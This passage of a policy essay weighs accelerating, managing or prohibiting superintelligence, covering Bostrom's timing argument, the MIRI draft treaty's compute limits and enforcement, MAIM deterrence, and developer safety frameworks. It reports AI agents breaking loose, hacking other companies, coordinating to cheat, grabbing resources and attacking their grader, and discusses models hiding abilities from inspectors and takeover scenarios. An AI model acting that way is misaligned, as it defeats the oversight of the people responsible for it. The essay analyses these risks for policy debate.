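The essay argues that without the astronomical numbers, the choice comes down to ordinary trade-offs. Its author would accept a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not ten years for one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. (At 170,000 deaths a day, it would be about 620 million.) One percentage point of 8 billion people is 80 million lives, so if we simply count deaths and suppose that AI could prevent all of them, a year's delay saves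 more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk by more than only about 0.8 points. The essay favours acceleration mainly because its author thinks the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. It says planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. But unlike an early plane crash, an AI failure that caused extinction would leave no one to learn from it.

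### What people want, and who decides

Häggström objects that the paper ignores what people now alive want. He writes that the average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would not say 95 per cent or even 1 per cent, and would probably think the question was crazy. He has no survey to support this, but it is easy to believe, because many people show little interest in living for centuries and many want their grandchildren to have a future whether or not they live to see it themselves.

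Bostrom discusses concern for other people only briefly. He thinks its effects roughly cancel out, since someone old may want to wait for the sake of a grandchild, while someone young may want to hurry for the sake of a parent. This leaves out anyone not yet born. Critics imagine a case in which everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. If only the welfare of existing people counted, there would be little wrong with this, yet almost everybody would consider it a catastrophe.

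Bostrom has replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that the implications of each component are worth working out. He also points out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future generations, so the view is closer to ordinary politics than his critics suggest. He had planned to analyse the best timing from the impersonal perspective too, but set that aside because the paper was already long.

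Häggström is not satisfied with this kind of answer. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer lets readers take away a bold claim but defends only a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. Bostrom has conceded that people may well quote the paper this way. The title does limit it to "existing people", and the introduction explains the restriction. But the abstract opens by comparing developing superintelligence to risky surgery, without qualification, and a reader could easily miss that the comparison depends on whose interests count.

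Some critics also question whether superintelligence is the only cure for ageing. Bostrom accepts that if ordinary medicine found a way to stop ageing, people could reasonably wait longer. In the scenario with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to about six if deaths fall sharply when AGI arrives. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. The essay against the longtermist argument gives a reason to doubt that specialised medical AI would achieve it. New treatments depend on whole industries, as MRI scanners depended on plants that could liquefy helium. Speeding up all of those industries would take general-purpose agents, which on this view are both the most useful AI systems and the most dangerous.

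Even people who care only about themselves would disagree about when to launch superintelligence. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds. If society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, as many ethicists think it should, Bostrom's model favours an even earlier launch. Bostrom rejects the objection that people have had their fair share of life by about 70. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that very old people value the time they have left, but the study did not cover whether they would risk everyone else's lives to get more.

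The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation and is the only one who dies if it fails, whereas a few companies or governments would decide on superintelligence for everybody. Häggström therefore wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone goes ahead. He does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban, but he is shocked that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Bostrom has replied that working out the trade-offs can help whoever decides, and that the outcome will probably not come from the most legitimate process anyway.

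A vote would not give everyone what they want either. If most people voted to wait, some dying people would lose a chance they would gladly have taken. But they would die of diseases they already had, whereas a launch without consent could kill billions of people who had chosen to wait.

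## The case for prohibiting it

Prohibitionists want to stop any company or government from building superintelligence because they believe it would impose an unacceptable risk on everyone else. Some argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Others argue only that the chance of this is too high to accept.

### The argument that everyone would die

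In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. MIRI, where both of them work, gives the argument in outline:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals.
3. It will very probably pursue the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

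MIRI adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy could still avert the catastrophe. Without that claim, the argument would support fatalism rather than a ban.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, briefly defends these premises. Companies are building agents that can carry out long tasks, and such agents have to pursue goals. But nobody writes those goals into the system. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well, and no one can read the weights well enough to predict what the system will do in situations unlike its training. Developers still fail at easier problems. Users can trick models into giving answers that the companies try to block, and some models lie or cheat on tasks despite their developers'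 efforts to prevent it.

A superintelligence might then kill people on purpose, for example to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. The hardest alignment problems are likely to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

Events in 2026 support part of this argument. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that agents at OpenAI began breaking loose in May and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. These events are good evidence that AI agents pursue goals and that training does not reliably give them the right ones, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because breaking into a company is far easier than defeating humanity.

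The most doubtful step in the argument is from wrong goals to lethal ones. Today's models have many faults but mostly do what people ask, and a superintelligence with slightly flawed values might leave humanity alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think a flaw that hardly matters in a weak system would matter enormously in one that could reshape the world to fit its goals. Present systems are too weak to test this, so their mostly good behaviour is only limited reassurance.

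Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the whole argument. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he also called Amodei "deluded". LeCun has long held that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, developers cannot build a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, and the book's warning does not apply to whatever replaces them. That would remove the book's main reason for a ban without showing that the new techniques were safe.

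### A one-in-ten chance

People who doubt every premise may still end up with an alarming number. If each of the four has a 56 per cent chance of being true, supposing the earlier ones are, there is about a 10 per cent chance that all of them are. Scher and colleagues think this would be enough. Their weaker argument is roughly:

1. There is at least a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence, built as things stand, would cause human extinction.
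2. Governments do not accept anything like that risk in other fields.
3. An international halt would greatly reduce it.
4. So governments should halt development until the risk is much lower.

The 10 per cent figure comes from expert opinion. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, suggested it as a reasonable figure for the next 20 years, and later said he actually put the risk above 50 per cent. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", his former colleague Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces both posts.

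Other experts give lower figures. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Most respondents put the chance lower. These figures are also personal judgements about something that has never happened, so there is no record to check them against, as there is for estimates of aircraft failures.

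Scher and colleagues support the second premise by pointing to the nuclear industry, where regulators guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is fair for a risk that companies impose on people without their consent. But regulators also consider what people would lose without the technology, and patients often accept worse odds in surgery.

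Whether a 10 per cent risk justifies a long ban depends partly on whose lives are counted. A 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Some 62 million people die every year, so if superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, a ban lasting more than about 13 years would allow more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the whole risk. Scher and colleagues want governments to be ready to halt development for decades. To defend that, they need more than the 10 per cent estimate. They could reasonably count future generations, doubt that superintelligence would prevent most deaths, or hold that nobody may take such a risk with other people's lives.

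### Permanent and conditional bans

Sanders wants a permanent ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched on 22 October 2025, asks for a prohibition that governments would not lift before two conditions hold:

- There is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably.
- There is strong public buy-in.

The Statement had more than 15,000 signatures on its first day. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015. The Statement's own site has shown 71,390, which is probably an older figure. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry among the signatories.

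Supporters of the Statement do not all have the same policy in mind. The AI researcher Stuart Russell signed it but said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi similarly took it to forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, and expected this to have little effect on AI development for the next few years. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as an example of what the prohibition could look like, but it would stop companies from training new models at the scale of those they already sell. Signatures for the Statement are therefore poor evidence of support for the treaty.

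The conditions are also vague. The Statement does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, or whether the public has to agree in every country. A strict reading could make the ban permanent in practice. Researchers might also find it hard to agree that a kind of system is safe before anyone has built one, particularly if Bostrom is right that safety research will advance fastest once they can study an actual system.

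Scher and colleagues are more specific. Their agreement has no end date, but they suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts agree that the researchers' methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development.

A permanent ban needs a different argument, because alignment research could eventually remove the danger of extinction. Borretti gives one in *On Inevitability*. Suppose superintelligence is aligned and does every job better than people can. The state would no longer depend on human labour, so it would have little reason to educate its citizens or share wealth with them, and they could not threaten to strike. AI surveillance would stop them from rebelling. Borretti thinks laws and institutions would not protect people who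 had no economic value, and concludes that we must never build such a system.

This is a serious worry, but the conclusion is too strong. Pensioners and severely disabled people produce little, and many states support them anyway. Borretti could answer that they live among workers and voters the state depends on, and that this protection would disappear if nobody's work were needed. Whether it would disappear depends on who controls the AI, and people could settle that in more than one way before building it.

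### What the draft treaty would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition that Scher and colleagues hope nearly every country would join. They would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, and a technical body under them would run inspections and adjust the rules. Each party would promise not to build superintelligence or materially advance towards it.

The treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, and developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. The treaty therefore limits the computation that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic:

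| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² | Anyone may train without reporting it. |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers must report the run, hand over its code and data for review, and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree. |
| Over 10²⁴ | Nobody may train, unless the technical body makes an exception for something like medical research or self-driving cars. |

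Developers could go on running the models they already have, but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further. The upper limit was already below the state of the art when Scher and colleagues proposed it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods will produce more capable systems with the same amount.

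Limits on training can't be enforced if nobody knows where the chips are. Each country would therefore have 120 days to find every set of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility under inspection. Owners would keep their chips. Running at a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. People with small, unmonitored sets could therefore do modest work, but a banned training run would be very slow.

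Inspectors would check what the large facilities were doing by using cameras, measuring electricity use and rerunning declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operators would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to their destination, and the agreement would normally bar suppliers from selling them to countries outside it.

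The treaty would also ban research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scientists could still develop AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Whistleblowers would have a right to protection, and their families could get asylum.

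### What happens to a country that breaks the rules

A country that suspects another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation, and the other country would have five days to respond. The Executive Council could then order an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could call for sanctions or require the country to give up hardware.

As a last resort, any party with credible evidence could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. Parties could also take these measures against countries outside the agreement. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and the others could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities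 in June 2025 as a precedent. They say precedents show that such measures are possible, not that they will work.

Scher and colleagues also acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks. The world would forgo some benefits of better AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could leak commercial and military secrets. Companies and investors would lose money, and governments could abuse their new powers. They call research bans "normally a bad idea" and concede that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures such as chip tracking and hotlines between governments.

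### Can a few bottlenecks hold?

The case that a ban is feasible rests on how few people and companies can build advanced AI. Borretti points to two frontier companies and their enormous spending, and Scher and colleagues add that the supply chain is concentrated too. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the production of the specialised memory that AI chips use. Intelligence agencies can also easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000.

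This is a strong argument about AI as companies build it now, but the bottlenecks would weaken if developers needed less hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Individual discoveries can also cut the requirement suddenly. The transformer alone reduced it by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years' progress at the estimated rate.

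The restrictions on research are meant to prevent this. If they slowed the yearly improvement from a factor of three to 1.3 (an invented figure), the same thousandfold fall would take 26 years instead of six. The treaty could therefore last for decades if the research ban worked, but might fail within ten years if it did not. But researchers are harder to monitor than data centres, because a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new method in secret.

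A cheat could also spread training across many small sites. A hundred sets of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices and, if linking them caused no loss of speed, could perform 10²⁴ operations in a week. The treaty forbids this, and slow connections between sites would make it less efficient, but Scher and colleagues admit that sets of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take the same network 20 years, so unless algorithms also improved, distributed computing could exceed the treaty's limits much sooner than it could produce a superintelligence.

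American export controls give some indication of what controlling chips can achieve. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers have still trained strong models. Scher and colleagues counted DeepSeek's V3 among those near the state of the art in August 2025. They also note that China has begun to produce some notable AI chips of its own.

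Export controls may have slowed these companies, but they have not stopped them. The treaty would go much further because it would also cover chips inside China and the United States. But it needs China's consent, and China may be less willing to give it while the United States is using the same supply chain to hold Chinese companies back.

The treaty also becomes harder to enforce as AI improves. Scher and colleagues focused on training because, in August 2025, existing AI models did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. If the models people are still allowed to use can do AI research, inspectors must also monitor what those models are used for, which they warn would be more invasive and perhaps impossible. Agents have improved greatly since August 2025, so a treaty signed now would probably need tighter rules than the ones they drafted.

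### The campaign in 2026

Many more people called for restraint in 2026, though most asked for less than a ban. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a pledge promoted by online video makers with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

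*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) made a clearer demand for prohibition in March. Its supporters include an American teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The text, reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the Statement's two conditions. It also opposes any AI designed so that it can copy itself, improve itself without human direction or resist being shut down.

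The summer's hacking incidents brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in September. *Statement*, the response by FLI's president (Aguirre, 2026), describes the week's events. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI. The next day, Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre's own demands included licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI that improves itself. On 23 September, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti went further in a Time essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), urging governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

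Trump's refusal is a bigger obstacle to the MIRI treaty than any shortage of signatures, because the United States would have to lead it. Opposition also comes from outside the White House. *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, a Townhall opinion piece from 10 September 2026, recommends regulation and better security instead of a ban.

Even if Congress passed Sanders's bill, it would not bind developers in China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

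### What polls show

Campaigners often cite polls as evidence that the public supports a ban. Hardin reports that in an American poll the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement, 64 per cent wanted developers to hold off on superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe and controllable. Support for robust regulation was 73 per cent, and only 5 per cent supported what the institute calls "the status quo of fast, unregulated development".

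The poll's wording makes it easy to agree, because few people would say that a company should release a product before anyone knows it is safe. People can agree with that principle without supporting inspections, limits on research or air strikes. Max Tegmark, FLI's president at the time, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but 95 per cent is the share who did not choose the status quo, and some of them may have had no opinion.

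FLI commissioned another poll of 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, in which more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). The pollsters asked people to choose between pairs of opposing statements, which shows which way they lean but can make weak preferences look firm. To find out how many voters would support a real ban, a pollster would have to mention its possible downsides for them, such as slower medical progress or a smaller pension fund.

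### Enforcement between superpowers

Many critics say a ban would be unenforceable. The treaty is particularly weak here because its Executive Council must agree unanimously before it orders an inspection or punishes a violation. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and, in the end, on a threat to attack a nuclear-armed country.

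Scher and colleagues answer that both governments would run their own verification and that neither would want to cheat once it understood the danger. In a trust dilemma, that could be enough. But it makes the treaty depend on leaders sharing a fear that, by Scher and colleagues' own account, they did not have in 2025. Smith, who takes the danger seriously, considers frightening China one of two things still missing from the discussion of AI safety. (The other is frightening sceptics.)

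Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger arrangement, in which American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's large data centres that let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. Another option is chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either would let countries punish cheating without going to war. But these devices must withstand tampering by a powerful state, and Scher and colleagues think they need another two to five years of development.

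### Whether a ban would lead to tyranny

Governments enforcing the treaty would monitor computers, watch scientists and punish forbidden research. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would endanger freedom far more than this enforcement would. A private company would probably build it with little public oversight, and if it stayed under human control, one to ten people might command the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest limiting inspectors' powers to what the ban requires and making inspections as transparent as possible.

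The reply is persuasive if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon and concentrate power as they expect. If it is decades away, people would live under the monitoring for a long time to avoid a distant danger. The treaty would itself concentrate power. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the Executive Council could adopt them without a vote of the full membership, so two governments could rewrite rules that bind nearly all the others. Scher and colleagues accept this because a small council can act quickly, and they expect it to admit more members.

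### Cures, definitions and the length of the halt

Prohibitionists answer the worry about losing cures by arguing that medicine does not need superintelligence. Researchers could keep using today's models and build specialised ones, with permission to exceed the training limits if the technical body judged the work safe. This would preserve many of the benefits of AI, but not all of them if, as some accelerationists argue, curing ageing requires general-purpose agents that can speed up whole industries. In that case, prohibitionists have to accept that some people will die who might have lived, and argue that building superintelligence is still not worth the risk.

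Others think it is too early to ban something that nobody can define. Scher and colleagues would get around this by regulating computation, which inspectors can measure, and letting the technical body revise the limits. Governments have used similar proxies before. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although the two sides' real concern was the weapons that larger tests would help to develop. A limit on computation will forbid some harmless models and may miss a dangerous one built by a new method. But if governments wait for a better definition, chips will spread, and a dangerous model could exist before anyone recognises it.

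A more moderate critic might support a pause of a few years, during which AI systems do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues agree that five years might reduce the risk substantially. But they doubt that early AGI systems could solve alignment quickly, and more capable systems would be more dangerous to rely on. Researchers would also need a way to tell whether the systems were sabotaging the work. Since nobody knows how long alignment will take, Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement that can last for decades but that governments can end early if the research goes well.

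## Managed development and the demand for more study first

Even if advocates of managed development and supporters of a conditional ban agreed about every danger of AI and every test a system should pass, they would disagree about what developers may do before anyone knows whether a system passes. Managed development allows building to continue unless a stated condition fails, while a conditional ban forbids building until the stated conditions hold.

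Suppose inspectors test a new model and cannot tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or is hiding one. The developer can continue if the rule stops only projects that inspectors have found dangerous, but must wait if the rule stops every project they have not found safe. Such unclear results are likely. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, notes Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

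The two positions overlap, because a licence that demands proof of safety before every training run is effectively a ban. Most proposals for managed development are much less strict, and they differ in who would do the managing.

### Protective technologies first

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) explains why the order of inventions can matter. A pathogen that would devastate one population may hardly affect another that already has immunity. Likewise, long-range nuclear missiles would be less dangerous if countries had built an effective missile shield first.

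Speeding up or slowing down all research equally doesn't change the order in which technologies arrive. If a dangerous technology is eight years away and the defence against it is ten, halving the speed of all research puts them 16 and 20 years away, and the dangerous technology still comes first. To get the defence first, people have to speed it up or slow down the dangerous technology, which means they have to be able to tell the two apart.

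That is often difficult. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Nielsen quotes, wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". In AI, for example, researchers concerned with alignment helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which also made chatbots into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

Nielsen also argues that alignment can add to the danger. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could help a dictator or a doomsday cult do enormous damage, so he thinks the main question is how much power a system confers, whoever or whatever directs it. And some discoveries might be so cheap to use and so hard to defend against that no defense invented beforehand would help. The only protection would be not to make those discoveries, which is what the prohibitionists conclude.

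Differential development is still good advice where safety work is clearly distinct from capabilities work. Better security for AI companies' computers, for example, does little to make models more capable. But differential development isn't enough if the most useful safety research also produces better AI.

### The developer's case

AI companies manage themselves through safety frameworks. In a typical framework, a company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It tests its models for that ability and promises stronger safeguards once a model crosses a set threshold. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The added safeguards make it more expensive to continue, but the frameworks seldom oblige a company to stop, especially since Anthropic dropped its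 pledge to pause.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei explains why he thinks developers should continue. He argues that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that its creation was "probably inevitable" once people invented the transistor. If one company stopped, he writes, others would build it nearly as fast, and authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped. He sees no way to make those countries stop, and calls even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable".

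He does see room for a slight slowdown. Democracies could deny authoritarian countries advanced chips for a few years and use the resulting lead to build more carefully, while laws and industry standards kept their own companies from racing each other.

Amodei wants those laws to be as light as possible. Regulations can destroy economic value and often backfire, and he allows that the sceptics they coerce may be right about the risks. He therefore recommends limited rules while people learn whether the evidence supports stronger ones. He is also cautious because lines that his own company, Anthropic, drew in advance sometimes looked silly later.

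Both sides in this dispute are asking for more study. Prohibitionists want it before companies build, and Amodei wanted it before governments restrict them.

Häggström objects to how Amodei treats people who expect catastrophe. Amodei complains that some of them use language reminiscent of science fiction, yet he describes his own goal as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He also says that people who don't build AI every day misjudge how often neat theories about it turn out wrong. Häggström calls this an appeal to authority and argues that if laboratory work has shown Amodei that a misaligned superintelligence would be less dangerous than the theory predicts, Amodei should explain the reasoning.

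Häggström is right about that. AI has surprised theorists many times, but those surprises are also a reason to doubt the neat theory that careful developers will stay in control. Häggström's other complaint, that Amodei might launch a superintelligence without everyone else's informed consent, applies to the whole framework system, because companies choose the thresholds and the public has no vote on them.

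By September Amodei's position had changed a great deal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, for two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second is the hacking incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

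He had said in January that stronger evidence of a concrete danger would change his mind, and this was roughly what he had described. But the evidence for slowing down came from an accident. The agents did little damage, but nobody had arranged for the warning to come while the systems were still weak.

### Deterrence between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to manage the development of superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published and later joined Meta to lead its superintelligence laboratory. They reject both a hands-off policy and a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which they expect would provoke China.

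The best-known proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and could ultimately bomb the data centres. Each state knows this, so it has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the great powers. They want to make it more stable by setting out the steps of escalation in advance, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections. The rest of their strategy is to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to make the country's own economy and armed forces more competitive.

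Ordinary AI development can continue under this arrangement. What stops is a sprint for dominance, and the judges are hostile intelligence agencies.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. A nuclear attacker can expect the victim to retaliate afterwards, however well the attack goes. MAIM works only if rivals find and disable the project *before* it succeeds. Suppose a bid for dominance costs K and would bring a gain of G, and rivals stop it with probability *q*. If the only penalty for being caught is the wasted cost, the bid is worthwhile whenever

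(1 − *q*) × G > K.

If the gain from success is ten times the loss from trying, rivals need more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project to deter it. They could raise the penalty by threatening wider retaliation, but that brings back the risk of nuclear war. A project is also much harder to recognise than a missile launch. The decisive step might be a change in how a company uses data centres it already has, and AI research might then speed up so much that rivals have only weeks to act.

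MAIM has one advantage over the treaties that prohibitionists propose, because it doesn't require anyone to sign an agreement. But without a signed agreement, no one can be sure what the rules are.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, reject most of the assumptions behind these plans. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that its effects will be enormous, but that people will control it and take decades to absorb it. They also reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI itself will decide its future.

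"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products. Invention can be fast while the other two stages are slow. When factory owners replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

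On this view, there will be time to respond to problems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples include stronger cybersecurity, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and research that reduces uncertainty. They oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because such restrictions are difficult to enforce and make society depend on those organisations never failing.

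Their argument from slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals and factories, but weak for AI companies. A company can start using its own new model on the day it finishes training, and its engineers don't face the risks to patients that slow adoption in hospitals. If AI speeds up AI research, the most important adoption will happen where there are the fewest barriers. The incident at OpenAI also counts against their confidence in ordinary methods of control, though they could reply that it was a failure of computer security and that they recommend better security.

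Prohibitionists would point out that resilience is no help against human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction scenarios are too speculative to justify giving governments drastic powers, so this dispute is about how likely those scenarios are.

### What AI 2040 proposes

The most detailed plan for managed development is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project calls the "least bad plan" it knows of. Under the plan, the United States and China first declare their chips and stop new training runs while they negotiate. Training then resumes at roughly its historical pace, under rules that prohibit a rapid intelligence explosion. Frontier companies publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques so that outsiders can find mistakes and no project pulls far ahead in secret. Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies and could verify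 what the others were doing, without a single global regulator.

Verification depends on knowing where the chips are. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each country would move its chips to licensed sites, where the other's auditors would check that monitoring equipment was working. Other auditors at the chip factories would make sure that new chips went to the same sites. If the deal collapsed, each side could disable chips that the other had installed since signing.

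The Americans could then be confident of accounting for at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips. The missing 1.5 per cent could still matter. If China had the equivalent of five million H100s (an invented figure), 1.5 per cent would be 75,000, which could carry out a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about five months at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for their treaty.

Under a complete halt, a secret project can eventually overtake everyone else. The *AI 2040* plan makes this less likely by letting supervised companies, which have far more chips, keep advancing. But their progress also brings everyone closer to superintelligence, so the plan is safer than a ban only if alignment researchers use the ten years well.

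The politics are the least convincing part. A commenter on the announcement points out that American leaders would have to accept the safety researchers' whole picture of AI by about 2028. A government that believed superintelligence was coming might take over the companies instead. The timing is also tight. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the AI Futures Project now forecasts an intelligence explosion in 2027.

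### What would people have to know?

The demand for more study first is larger than it sounds, because it covers several kinds of knowledge. To certify that a system is safe enough, someone would have to know what it can do, what it tends to do and whether its behavior in tests predicts its behavior elsewhere. Certifying the next system before anyone builds it would also require knowing whether today's methods will work on a more capable one.

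Nielsen explains why it is hard to settle by argument how dangerous superintelligence would be. If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence, so the description reveals little about what a superintelligence could do. A very convincing warning might also lead people to prevent the disaster, and then they would never learn whether the warning was accurate. People who insist on a full demonstration of the danger before acting may therefore be asking for proof that only the catastrophe could provide.

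Experiments are more promising, and Amodei thinks they have recently become much more useful. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he saw no good way to use the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, and studying them would have been like doing psychology on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for research. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

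If Amodei is right, a ban in 2023 would have wasted much of its first few years. Bostrom prefers a brief pause just before deployment for similar reasons. But Amodei's comparison also implies that researchers may learn little about a superintelligence from today's experiments, because it could differ from current models as much as current models differ from those of 2023.

### Who would certify it?

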